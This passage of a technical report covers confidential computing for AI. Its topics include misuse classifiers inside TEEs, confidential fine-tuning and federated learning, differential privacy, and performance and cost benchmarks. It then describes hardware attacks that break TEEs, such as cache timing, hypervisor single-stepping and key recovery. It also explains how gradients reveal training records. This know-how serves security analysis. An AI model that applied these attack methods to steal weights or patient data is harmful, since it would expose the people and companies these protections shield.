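Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations involves serious misuse, and the classifier catches 90% of those but flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 10 million conversations, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be genuine.

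A provider that can read the conversations can sort these alerts by hand or with a slower, better model. If it sees only categories and severities, it has to choose between suspending innocent customers and ignoring most alerts. Hospitals would suffer more than most customers, since staff in their microbiology laboratories ask legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens every day. Under OpenAI's appeal process, a customer may have to hand over prompts it was paying to keep private in order to prove its innocence, though it can choose which ones to share.

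A second, more accurate classifier inside the TEE could check each flagged conversation before any alert leaves. If it removed 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept all the real cases, 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100, and nearly half the remaining alerts would be genuine. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. The company would also struggle to improve either classifier, because its engineers cannot read the conversations that the classifiers got wrong.

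### Changes to the rules

The five-bit limit depends on the rules staying the same. If the company could change them secretly, it could add one that raised a low-severity "fraud" alert whenever a prompt contained a certain patient's name. Each alert would still carry only a category and a severity, but the company would know that the name had appeared. By repeatedly changing the rule, it could search the hospital's conversations one yes-or-no question at a time.

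The measurement must therefore cover the classifier's weights, rules and thresholds as well as its program, so that the hospital's software can refuse rules that nobody has approved. Public logs like those *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes would also let an auditor check later which rules applied on a given day.

Publishing the rules would help attackers, who could test their prompts against a copy of the classifier until none triggered an alert. The company could instead publish only a hash of the rules and let an independent auditor read them in confidence. The hospital would then know that the rules had changed and that the auditor had approved the change, but it would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

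Auditing also takes time that the company may not have. When a new attack method spreads, the company wants to update its classifier within hours. Tetali counts incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such designs. As a compromise, urgent new rules could take effect at once, but they could only refuse requests inside the TEE. The company would receive no alerts from these rules until the auditor had read them.

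## Training and fine-tuning on data that must stay secret

Training changes a model's weights, while answering prompts leaves them fixed. Suppose the hospital wants the diagnostic model to do better on its own patients, many of whom have a lung disease that is rare elsewhere. It can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on the hospital's records. Each party then has something to lose if the other takes the new weights away.

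### What training adds to the secrets

In each training step, the program runs a batch of records through the model, measures the error and calculates the gradients. These can give away the records behind them. Take a layer that computes z = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input and W and b hold its weights. If the vector d describes how the error changes with each entry of z, then for a single record

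gradient for W = d xᵀ  and  gradient for b = d

Anyone who sees the weight and bias gradients that a fully connected layer produces for a single record can recover the layer's input by dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching nonzero entry of the bias gradient. In the model's first layer, that input is the record itself. Training on a batch adds the records' gradients together, which makes the records harder to separate but does not reliably hide them.

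Training software also keeps optimizer state, which is information carried over from earlier steps. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. Both derive from the training records, so they need the same protection as the gradients.

Optimizer state makes checkpoints very large. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 GPUs. If Adam stores each weight and its two averages at four bytes each, a checkpoint takes up nearly 5 terabytes, six times as much as the weights alone at two bytes each. A confidential training program has to encrypt the whole checkpoint every time it saves one. Over weeks of training some machines will fail, and each replacement has to pass attestation before it can decrypt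 the latest checkpoint and join the run.

GPUs also exchange far more data during training than during inference. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different records. After each batch, the GPUs have to combine their gradients, usually by passing pieces around a ring. With N GPUs, this takes 2(N − 1) rounds, half to add up the pieces and half to distribute the totals. In every round, each GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. For a model with 8 billion weights on eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 28 gigabytes per training step.

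Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, identify the exchange of gradients between GPUs as the main reason confidential training slows down on several GPUs. Training software normally sends gradients in many small bundles so that the GPUs can keep calculating while the data travels. Encryption adds overhead to every bundle, so fewer, larger bundles work better in confidential mode.

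### A fine-tuning job, step by step

The company will not give the hospital its weights, and the hospital will not give the company its records. They can bring the two together in a TEE on the cloud provider's machines:

1. The company and the hospital agree on a training program and on who will receive the result. Both read the source code, and both calculate the measurement they expect.
2. The company encrypts its base model under its own key, and the hospital encrypts its records under a different one. They upload both files to the cloud provider, which can read neither.
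3. The confidential virtual machine starts with its GPUs in confidential mode, and the hardware signs reports of what it has loaded.
4. Each party's key service checks the reports independently and releases its key to the TEE, as for inference. If either party refuses, the job cannot start.
5. The program decrypts the model and the records in private memory and trains. It encrypts its checkpoints under a key that only the same program can obtain.
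6. The program encrypts the adapted weights to the recipient named in the agreement. The TEE then shuts down, and its memory keys disappear with it.

*EnclaveX* adds a safeguard between steps 3 and 5. When Kubernetes manages the confidential virtual machines, its administrator can open a session inside one with full privileges and could take any keys held by the machine as a whole. In *EnclaveX*, a module in the virtual machine's kernel measures the training program and signs the result. A separate service, which runs in its own TEE and holds the owner's policy, sends the keys only to that program. The design also disables memory dumps, which an administrator could otherwise search for the keys.

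The rule about who receives the adapted weights is part of the measured program. If the company changed the recipient's public key from the hospital's to its own, the measurement would change and the hospital's key service would refuse to release the records. The parties have several options:

| Who receives the result | Risk to the hospital | Risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It can search the weights for traces of the records | Little |
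| The hospital | Little | The hospital can copy the model |
| The hospital, but only an adapter | Little | Little, because the adapter does not work without the base model |
| Nobody; only an attested inference program can decrypt the weights | The model's answers may repeat parts of records | Customers can still imitate the model from its answers |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the base model stays unchanged. For each large matrix W in the model, the program trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, then B and A together have less than 1% as many weights as W. The hospital can store the adapter and send it back, encrypted, whenever it wants to use the model.

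Checking a training program is harder than checking an inference program. An inference program should output only short texts, so a large file leaving the TEE would look suspicious, but a training program is supposed to output gigabytes of weights. A dishonest company could write a training program that hides patient records in the last bit of every weight. In a model with 8 billion weights, those bits could hold a gigabyte of text, and the model would still work almost as well. If the company will receive the weights, the hospital has to examine how the program calculates them as well as where it sends them.

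NVIDIA describes Super Protocol, a commercial marketplace where a developer can lease a base model to build an AI agent. Dataset owners and providers of confidential hardware also take part.

### Sealing a model from its own maker

The table's last option hides the adapted weights from both parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have proposed extending this to all of training, so that even the company that owns a dangerous model cannot read its weights. The training program would generate the random starting weights and the encryption key inside the TEE and save only encrypted checkpoints. The company's staff could still train, test and use the model through approved programs, but a bribed engineer or a thief with an administrator's password would get only ciphertext.

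*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, says that a TEE could in principle protect a model throughout its life, but describes private inference as the easier deployment. One reason is that large training runs don't fit within the largest protected area NVIDIA offers, which is one rack of 72 GPUs. A run with 16,000 GPUs, like Llama 3's, would fill more than 220 such racks. Newer GPUs are faster, so a similar run would now need fewer, but it would still have to extend the protection across an ordinary network.

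Training across several sites is harder still. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to stay within one building and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Anything above the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media. Gradients contain one number for every weight, so a full exchange between two sites is about as large as the model. Under RAND's example limit of 5% of the weights' size per year, even one exchange compressed a hundredfold would use more than two months' allowance. Thiergart and colleagues list geographically distributed training as a key open question.

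Sealing the weights would also change how engineers work. When the error suddenly jumps during a run, they look at the weights, the gradients and the batch that caused the problem. In a sealed run they would see only the output of approved programs, and every new diagnostic tool would need an audit first. Engineers also change the training code during a run, so someone would often have to approve a new version to receive the key. Whoever had that power could also approve a program that exports the weights, so the owner would have to divide it among people unlikely to conspire, or give part of it to an outsider.

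Gekker and colleagues identify practical barriers to deploying confidential AI that would be especially serious for training on secret data. Companies struggle to manage keys at scale and to fit attestation into the systems that build and release their software. They also lack monitoring tools that work inside the confidential boundary and are unsure how to respond to an incident without inspecting the TEE's contents.

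### Pooling records from several owners

One hospital may have only a few hundred patients with a particular lung disease. If ten hospitals each encrypt their records under their own keys and release those keys to the same attested program, the program can train on all the records together. No hospital sees another's records, and any hospital can stop the job by withholding its key.

Some owners cannot let their records leave the building, even in encrypted form. They can use federated learning instead. A central server sends the current model to every participant, which trains it on local records and returns the updated weights or the gradients. The server then calculates a weighted average,

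w = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_k/n) w_k

where w_i is the model returned by participant i, n_i is its number of records and n is the total. The server sends out the new model w, and the cycle repeats.

An ordinary server would see each hospital's update separately and could try to reconstruct records from it. A TEE solves this by releasing only the average. Each participant checks the server's attestation and sends its update over a channel that ends inside the TEE. Secure multi-party computation can do the same without trusted hardware, but *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that a TEE requires less work from the participants. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture, also uses confidential virtual machines instead of multi-party computation because of cost.

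Averaging models gives little protection when the group is small. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's model exactly.

The participants may also need their own TEEs. NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* (2023) proposes protecting local training at each hospital as well as the central server, so that nobody at the hospital can copy the company's model. Intel's OpenFL uses SGX this way. It also lets the server verify which code produced an update, which makes it harder for a participant to sabotage the shared model.

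Banks have tested federated learning against fraud, since criminals often move money through several banks and no single bank sees the whole pattern. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, planned a trial with Google Cloud in 2024. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a design in which the server that combines the banks' updates runs in a TEE. Swift (2025) worked with 13 banks and reported that, on ten million artificial transactions, the shared model was twice as effective at finding known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data. Artificial fraud may be easier to detect than real fraud, and Swift did not plan to use real transactions until a second phase. The result is better evidence for training across banks than for TEEs, which Swift's announcement does not mention.

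### Google's keyboard models

Google already uses a much larger system to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on what people type. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google moved this training from phones into TEEs. In the old system, each phone calculated gradients while charging and connected to Wi-Fi. When Google trained a Japanese model this way over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but could not finish it.

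In the new system, a phone checks a public log for an access policy that lists every program allowed to process its training data, then encrypts the data and uploads it once. The policy contains the full text of the training program, so outside experts can read it. A key management service, itself a group of TEEs, gives the decryption keys only to the programs listed in the policy. The main TEE checks the attestation of each worker machine before sharing work with it. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

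The keys expire, which limits how long Google can use the data. In an example from Daly and colleagues, keys last 30 days, so if collection takes six days, the program has 24 days left to produce results. Google enforces this limit only on a best-effort basis.

Typed text, which never left the phone in the old system, is now stored encrypted on Google's servers, so an attacker who broke the TEEs could read it. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations.

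Google has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights this way, on as few as 14 machines. Llama 3's largest version is about 40,000 times larger than that. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs in the worker TEEs and faster communication between machines. For hospitals, they cite a federated system that Linardos and colleagues built to train on medical records from several institutions, but they do not say that it uses TEEs.

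### Why a sealed model can still repeat a record

A TEE controls who can watch the training, but it doesn't change what the model learns. A language model learns to give a high probability to the text it sees. Suppose one record reads "the harbourmaster of a small island, aged 61, has HIV". No other record helps the model predict the diagnosis, so it can reduce its error only by learning that record. A user who then types the first half of the sentence may get the diagnosis. The extraction attacks by Carlini and others worked in roughly this way.

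Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is 0.1, including the harbourmaster's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small extra probability δ. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little. These are worst-case limits, so actual leakage may be much lower.

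Training programs usually achieve this by clipping and adding noise. The program shortens each person's gradient g_i to a maximum length C, adds the results and then adds random noise:

g = (1/B) · [Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise with standard deviation σC]

Here B is the number of people in the batch and σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping stops an unusual record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Because the noise also obscures what the model should learn, stronger privacy usually makes the model less accurate.

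A TEE can prove to outsiders that the program adds this noise. In some federated designs, each participant contributes a share of the noise, and a hostile server could create fake participants that add none. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* avoids this by having the TEE add all the noise.

The host could also try to remove the noise by restarting the program. If it made the program release the same result 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the releases would reduce the noise to a tenth. Google's system therefore records which results have already left the TEE. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It is allowed to restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, which would make it release the round 200 model a second time.

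### What differential privacy costs

Google measures privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which describes the loss with a single number ρ. A standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Google tested an English model trained in TEEs against the one then in use, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old one, which Google describes as a privacy budget three times smaller. With δ set at one in 100 million, however, ε falls only from about 7.5 to 4.2. The worst-case factor drops from about 1,800 to 66, a large improvement but still a fairly weak formal guarantee.

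The improvement came mainly from better scheduling. Because all the uploads were available in advance, the program could use each device's data equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. Over 5,000 rounds, it used each device's data at most three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. For a ρ of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, whereas the old one would have needed 9.54.

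Both models in Google's test used differential privacy, so the test does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using it. The loss is probably much greater for a hospital than for Google. Each training round for Gboard's English model used uploads from 6,500 devices, out of 11.8 million uploads in total, so 5,000 rounds used each upload about 2.75 times. On the same schedule, a hospital with 50,000 patients would use each patient's data 650 times and need far more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. Smaller batches would reduce the repetition, but the same noise would then hide more of what the model should learn. The hospital can reduce the loss of accuracy by starting from a model trained on public data, making only a few passes over its records, or pooling them with other hospitals' records.

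The guarantee also depends on what the program counts as one unit of data. If it treats each hospital visit separately, a patient with 40 visits gets much less protection than one with a single visit, so the program should clip all of a patient's data together. A secret that appears in thousands of patients' records, such as the hospital's unpublished treatment protocol, gets almost no protection, because the model can learn it without relying on any one patient's records.

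## What the protection costs in speed and money

Confidential mode hardly slows a GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at 99.8% of its ordinary speed. The delays arise on the encrypted paths between the CPU and the GPU and between GPUs. Depending on how often the software uses those paths, a model can lose 1% or more than a third of its throughput (tokens produced per second) on the same hardware.

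### Processors and the H100

*Confidential LLM Inference*, by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, compares processors with a GPU. They ran Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on Intel servers with and without TEEs. On a single processor chip, SGX cut throughput by about 5 to 6% and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7%. Some of the TDX loss comes from using a virtual machine, which cut throughput by 2 to 5% even without protection. With two processor chips, TDX cut throughput by 12 to 24%, because the chips encrypt what they send each other and the TDX software often placed data in the wrong chip's memory. Intel supplied hardware and other support for the study.

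Chrapek and colleagues also rented an H100 from Microsoft and ran the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights, on vLLM, an open-source model server. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8%. The reduction was smaller with longer prompts and larger batches (a batch is the group of requests that the GPU processes together), because the GPU then did more arithmetic for each transfer across the encrypted link.

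A test published in July 2026 found a larger penalty. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, rented a Google machine with one H100 and sent it a fixed 10 requests per second for Mistral-7B and 5 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. In confidential mode, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive from Mistral and 27.8% longer from Qwen3. The paper reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the confidential speed. Measured against the ordinary speed, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%.

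A busy service can slow down by more than these averages. With Qwen3, the confidential machine reached its maximum speed at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary one kept getting faster until 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because only the confidential machine was already at capacity. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15 to 25% more capacity. They did not trace the causes of the delay. They also ran the machine with Secure Boot off, although a production system would normally have it on to check the signatures on start-up software.

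### Two costs on the B200

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* does look for the causes. Khan, Asad and Grunseid, who wrote it, work for Confidential AI, a company that sells confidential AI and gains from a low figure. Their comparisons are well controlled, though. They ran each test twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks, and changed only the confidential settings. They attribute the lost time to two costs:

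extra time per step = (commands sent to the GPU × about 12 µs) + (data exchanged between GPUs × extra time per byte)

In each step, the model generates one token for every request in the batch. The processor directs this work by sending the GPU commands, such as an instruction to multiply two matrices. In confidential mode, these commands travel over an encrypted channel, and sending one took 15.7 microseconds, compared with 3.45 in ordinary mode. For models split across several GPUs, encryption also reduced the speed of direct transfers between the GPUs by 11 to 18%.

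Khan and colleagues tested the first cost by running Qwen3.5-9B on a single B200 with vLLM and a batch of eight, so each step produced eight tokens:

| | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,772 | 1,179 |
| Time per step | 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms | 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms |

Each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer. vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, and an extra 12 µs per command adds 2.22 milliseconds, which is almost all of the difference. When a step takes 50% longer, throughput in tokens per second falls by a third, so one study can report "50%" and another "33%" for the same result.

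The match does not show that the formula holds generally. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, the formula predicts 2.2 extra milliseconds, but Khan and colleagues measured 3.7. They treat 12 µs per command as a minimum because the added delay was about 31 µs per command when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential group.

Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another seller of confidential computing, found a different apparent cause when they profiled vLLM on a B300. Of the 1.56 seconds lost, 1.54 were spent on 1,138 small copies from the processor to the GPU. But when they rewrote the program to make those copies fewer or faster, it hardly sped up. Only a change in how vLLM schedules its work made a large difference, so the profile may have shown where the program waited without showing why.

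### Why stock software loses a third

Software can send fewer commands by recording a sequence of them once and having the GPU replay it with a single command. NVIDIA calls such a recording a CUDA graph. In the artificial test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one. vLLM splits its recording at every attention layer, so about 185 commands remain.

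Model servers also save time by having the processor prepare the next step while the newest tokens are copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode, the processor has to wait until the copy finishes, even though the copy is tiny. Khan and colleagues measured this with the standard version of SGLang, another open-source model server. Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% of its throughput, and at 64 simultaneous requests the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

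The fix is to have a separate thread wait for the copy while the main program continues. With this change and others from NVIDIA, a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 ran within 1% of its ordinary speed in the main test. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median slowdown was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3% of its speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The claim that confidential inference reduces speed by 1 to 3% is based on these tuned set-ups.

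The slowdown can also look small because the baseline is slow. Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's overlapping and found that confidential mode then reduced throughput by only about 1%, from 4,153 tokens per second to 4,104. But the ordinary machine reached 4,522 with overlapping on, so a customer who gives up overlapping for confidentiality loses 9% of throughput.

For the same reason, the gap can widen when software improves. On an H200, overlapping raised the ordinary speed from 3,174 to 3,497 tokens per second but left the confidential speed at about 3,100, so the loss grew from 1% to 11%. Faster GPUs have a similar effect because they shorten the arithmetic but not the fixed delays. With the same model and software, the loss was about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

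Other companies report a similar range. Tinfoil, which sells private inference, published *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) in June 2026. In its tests, the time between tokens grew by about 1% with a model server adapted to confidential mode, and by 30% to more than 100% with stock vLLM. NVIDIA tested a patched version of SGLang on B300 GPUs and lost 1.0 to 7.5% of throughput. Only two of its 14 test settings reached the 98% of ordinary performance that NVIDIA advertises, and the average loss was nearly 4%.

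All the figures near 1% come from companies that sell confidential AI or the chips for it. A company that sells a tuned service also benefits if stock software looks slow. But several of them found the same waiting problem and fixed it the same way, so the explanation is fairly convincing. The diagnostic company should still measure its own model before relying on the 1% figure.

### Batch size, answer length and splitting a model

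With stock software, larger batches reduce the relative slowdown because each step takes longer. The extra 2.28 milliseconds adds 50% to a 4.51-millisecond step but would add 15% to a 15-millisecond one. Verma and Drean saw this with Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on eight B300 GPUs. The time between tokens grew by 118% for a single request with a short prompt and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts.

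With tuned software on several GPUs, the loss instead grows as the number of simultaneous requests rises. MiniMax-M2.7 had no measurable loss with up to eight requests, but lost 5.4% with 64 or more. The patches had removed most of the fixed delay, but larger batches made the GPUs spend a greater share of each step exchanging data.

The length of the answer made a bigger difference. Khan and colleagues kept the prompt at 1,024 tokens, sent 32 requests at once to eight GPUs and varied only the output:

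| Answer length (tokens) | Ordinary tokens per second | Confidential tokens per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% |

When the GPUs process a prompt, they exchange results for all its tokens at once, and the encrypted link limits their speed. When they generate the answer, they exchange results for only one token per request at a time, and most of the delay from encryption overlaps with the time spent reading weights from memory, so it adds little time. A hospital that wants one-line answers about X-rays would therefore have a higher percentage overhead than one that wants full reports. The 1.1% in the last row comes from a single run. The researchers repeated that test five times in each of two sessions and measured losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

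The throughput loss also depends on how the company splits its model among GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides each layer's matrices among the GPUs, which must then combine their partial results in every layer. For MiniMax-M2.7, using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput, so the other four GPUs added little. With Kimi K2.6 on stock vLLM and a single request, Verma and Drean kept 59% of the ordinary throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

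Some models let the company avoid much of this traffic. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each token, and the company can put whole experts on different GPUs. Khan and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B this way, without dividing its attention layers, and its loss fell from 11.1% with 4,000-token prompts to 1.9% with 32,000-token prompts. When they divided MiniMax's attention layers between two GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% over the same range. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the number of GPUs also differed.

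Encryption may not be the main reason for the delays between GPUs. Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 µs per exchange on Blackwell, but also 9 to 13 µs on Hopper, which does not encrypt this link. They suspect the GPU's closed firmware is the cause. In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also have to add up partial results themselves, because the switches that normally do this as the data passes through can't read encrypted data.

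### Training

The second slowdown occurs at every training step, when the GPUs combine their gradients. Khan and colleagues trained a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200 GPUs, and each step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it, a 13% increase. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. They report that confidential training takes 10 to 13% longer, but this range leaves out their run with 8-bit numbers, in which each step took 24% longer.

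The hospital should probably expect a larger slowdown, since it would fine-tune an existing model. When Verma and Drean fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300 GPUs, protection reduced throughput by 21% when they adjusted all the weights and by 30% when they trained only an adapter. The adapter suits both the hospital and the company on security grounds, but protection slows its training more. Each step needs less arithmetic but almost as many commands, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

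### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these benchmarks measure a model that is already running. Khan and colleagues did not time attestation or the startup of a confidential virtual machine. Neither delays individual answers, but both add to the wait when a provider starts a new machine to meet a jump in demand.

Loading the weights can take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model into a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by copying through several secure connections in parallel. They had to open those connections in advance, which takes 5.2 seconds for eight. Activating a group of GPUs for a new customer took another 10 to 20 seconds.

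Slower traffic between servers could be the largest overhead missing from the Blackwell studies. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. Large services often read prompts on one server and write the answers on another, which requires sending the KV cache across the network. Sending a 3-gigabyte cache would take one second instead of less than a tenth of a second. None of the Blackwell studies measured a service that splits the work this way.

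The limits on the GPU's timers and profiling tools also make slow software harder to diagnose. Khan and colleagues found that one timing function could return negative durations. Some model servers use such timings to choose the fastest version of each operation, so they may choose a slower one in confidential mode. In an early test, the researchers measured a 16% performance loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They had to restart the machine between runs to get reliable results.

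Nobody has estimated the cost of the engineers' time. The patch that Yin and Wang wrote to restore overlapping has only about 30 lines, but they had already tried several others that hardly helped. Whether such work saves money depends mostly on how many machines a company runs. A machine that costs $6.98 an hour costs about $61,000 a year. A company that loses a third of its throughput needs 50% more machines to make up for it, which adds about $31,000 a year for each machine it had before. For a company with one machine, fixing the problem would save too little to pay an engineer for long, but a company with 1,000 machines would save about $31 million a year.

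### What clouds charge

In at least one region, Microsoft's list price is the same for confidential and ordinary machines. The price-tracking site CloudPrice listed a confidential machine with one H100 in East US 2 at $6.98 an hour in April 2026 (*Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*) and the ordinary version at the same price in May (*Standard NC40ads H100 v5*). Google adds a surcharge for each GPU, virtual processor core and gigabyte of memory. At the rates in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, a machine with one H100, 26 cores and 234 gigabytes costs about $1.10 an hour extra, or roughly $800 a month.

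| Machine | Ordinary price per hour | Added for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, one H100, 40 cores, East US 2 | $6.98 | Nothing |
| Google, one H100, 26 cores | Varies by region and contract | $1.10 |
| Google, no GPU, 32 cores, 120 GB | $1.58 | About $0.16 with TDX |

The price for the machine without a GPU comes from Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family* and applies to the C4 series. Google lists its TDX surcharge for the older C3 series, so the combined price of $1.74 is an estimate.

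Even at the same hourly price, confidential mode costs more per token because it runs more slowly. If Microsoft's machines ran Mistral-7B at the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, a million tokens would cost $1.33 in ordinary mode and $1.56 in confidential mode. With stock software that lost a third of its throughput in confidential mode, the same tokens would cost about $2.

### When a processor is cheaper than a GPU

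A GPU is worth its higher price only if it has enough work. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of running the smallest Llama 2 on an Intel processor with TDX and on a confidential H100, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens. The H100 cost up to twice as much per token for small batches and about the same at a batch of 128. With longer prompts, the H100 became cheaper at much smaller batches. At a batch of four, it went from 86% more expensive to about 10% cheaper when the prompt length doubled. The comparison used Google's discounted spot prices for the processors, so the exact crossover points will have moved.

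At the list prices above, the H100 machine costs four times as much per hour as the confidential machine without a GPU. The machine without a GPU is therefore cheaper for any job on which the H100 machine is less than four times as fast.

A processor is also cheaper than a GPU if one processor machine can handle all the requests and the GPU would sit idle most of the day. A small clinic that asks a few hundred short questions a day would pay about $42 a day for the processor or $168 for the GPU. The processor can still answer fast enough for a reader to keep up. On a single processor chip, the smaller Llama 2 models produced each token in less than the 200 milliseconds a person takes to read a word. The 70-billion-weight version did not fit in one chip's memory, and on two chips it took longer than 200 milliseconds per token.

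## Attacks on the hardware

Whether confidential mode is worth using depends on how hard it is to break. Researchers have broken SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP several times, and the attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs: a program on the same server, control of the hypervisor, or physical access to the machine. A thief with a stolen administrator password can control the hypervisor remotely but does not gain physical access.

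### Code on the same server

Two customers' programs on one server share parts of the processor, such as its caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. The hardware stops one program from reading the other's data, but each program still affects how fast the other runs. A spying program can fill part of a cache with its own data, wait, and time how long that data takes to load again. A slow load means the other program has used that part of the cache. If the hospital's program looks up each word of a doctor's question in a table, the location of each lookup depends on the word, so the pattern of cache use reveals something about the question.

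Programmers can avoid such leaks by writing code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. They do this for cryptographic software, but it is harder to do for all the code that handles text around a language model. Renting a whole server protects a customer from spying by other customers, but not by the host.

### Control of the hypervisor

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can see much more, because the hypervisor schedules the confidential virtual machine and manages its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews attacks in which a hostile hypervisor runs a virtual machine one instruction at a time, or sends it false interrupts to disrupt its work. A framework called TDXRay lets the host trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, down to single cache lines. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* classes all of the framework's side-channel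 techniques as already known and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. The company that writes the model server therefore has to prevent these leaks itself.

Other attacks exploit mistakes in the processor. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on SEV-SNP that researchers published in November 2026. Mior, from ETH Zurich, interferes with SEV-SNP's start-up, when a security processor fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers redirected those writes to a graphics card they controlled. Start-up finished without errors but left part of the real table unprotected, so they could read and change a virtual machine's memory. They succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports that described a harmless one.

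*Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the attack software-only. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server). The server must also have a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. The researchers tested one recent EPYC processor and consider two older generations potentially vulnerable.

Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, uses the hypervisor to make a virtual machine fail to start, then reads the data the virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had altered to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could get the same result by stepping through the program instead. The key to the company's weights would be exposed in the same way while the virtual machine decrypted the weights.

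### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Physical attacks mostly target the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. The processor encrypts everything it sends over these wires, but TDX and SEV-SNP use deterministic encryption:

C = E(K, A, P)

P is a block of data, A is its address, K is the virtual machine's key and C is the ciphertext. The same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose the diagnostic program writes each patient's result to address 40:

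| Patient | Data written to address 40 | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
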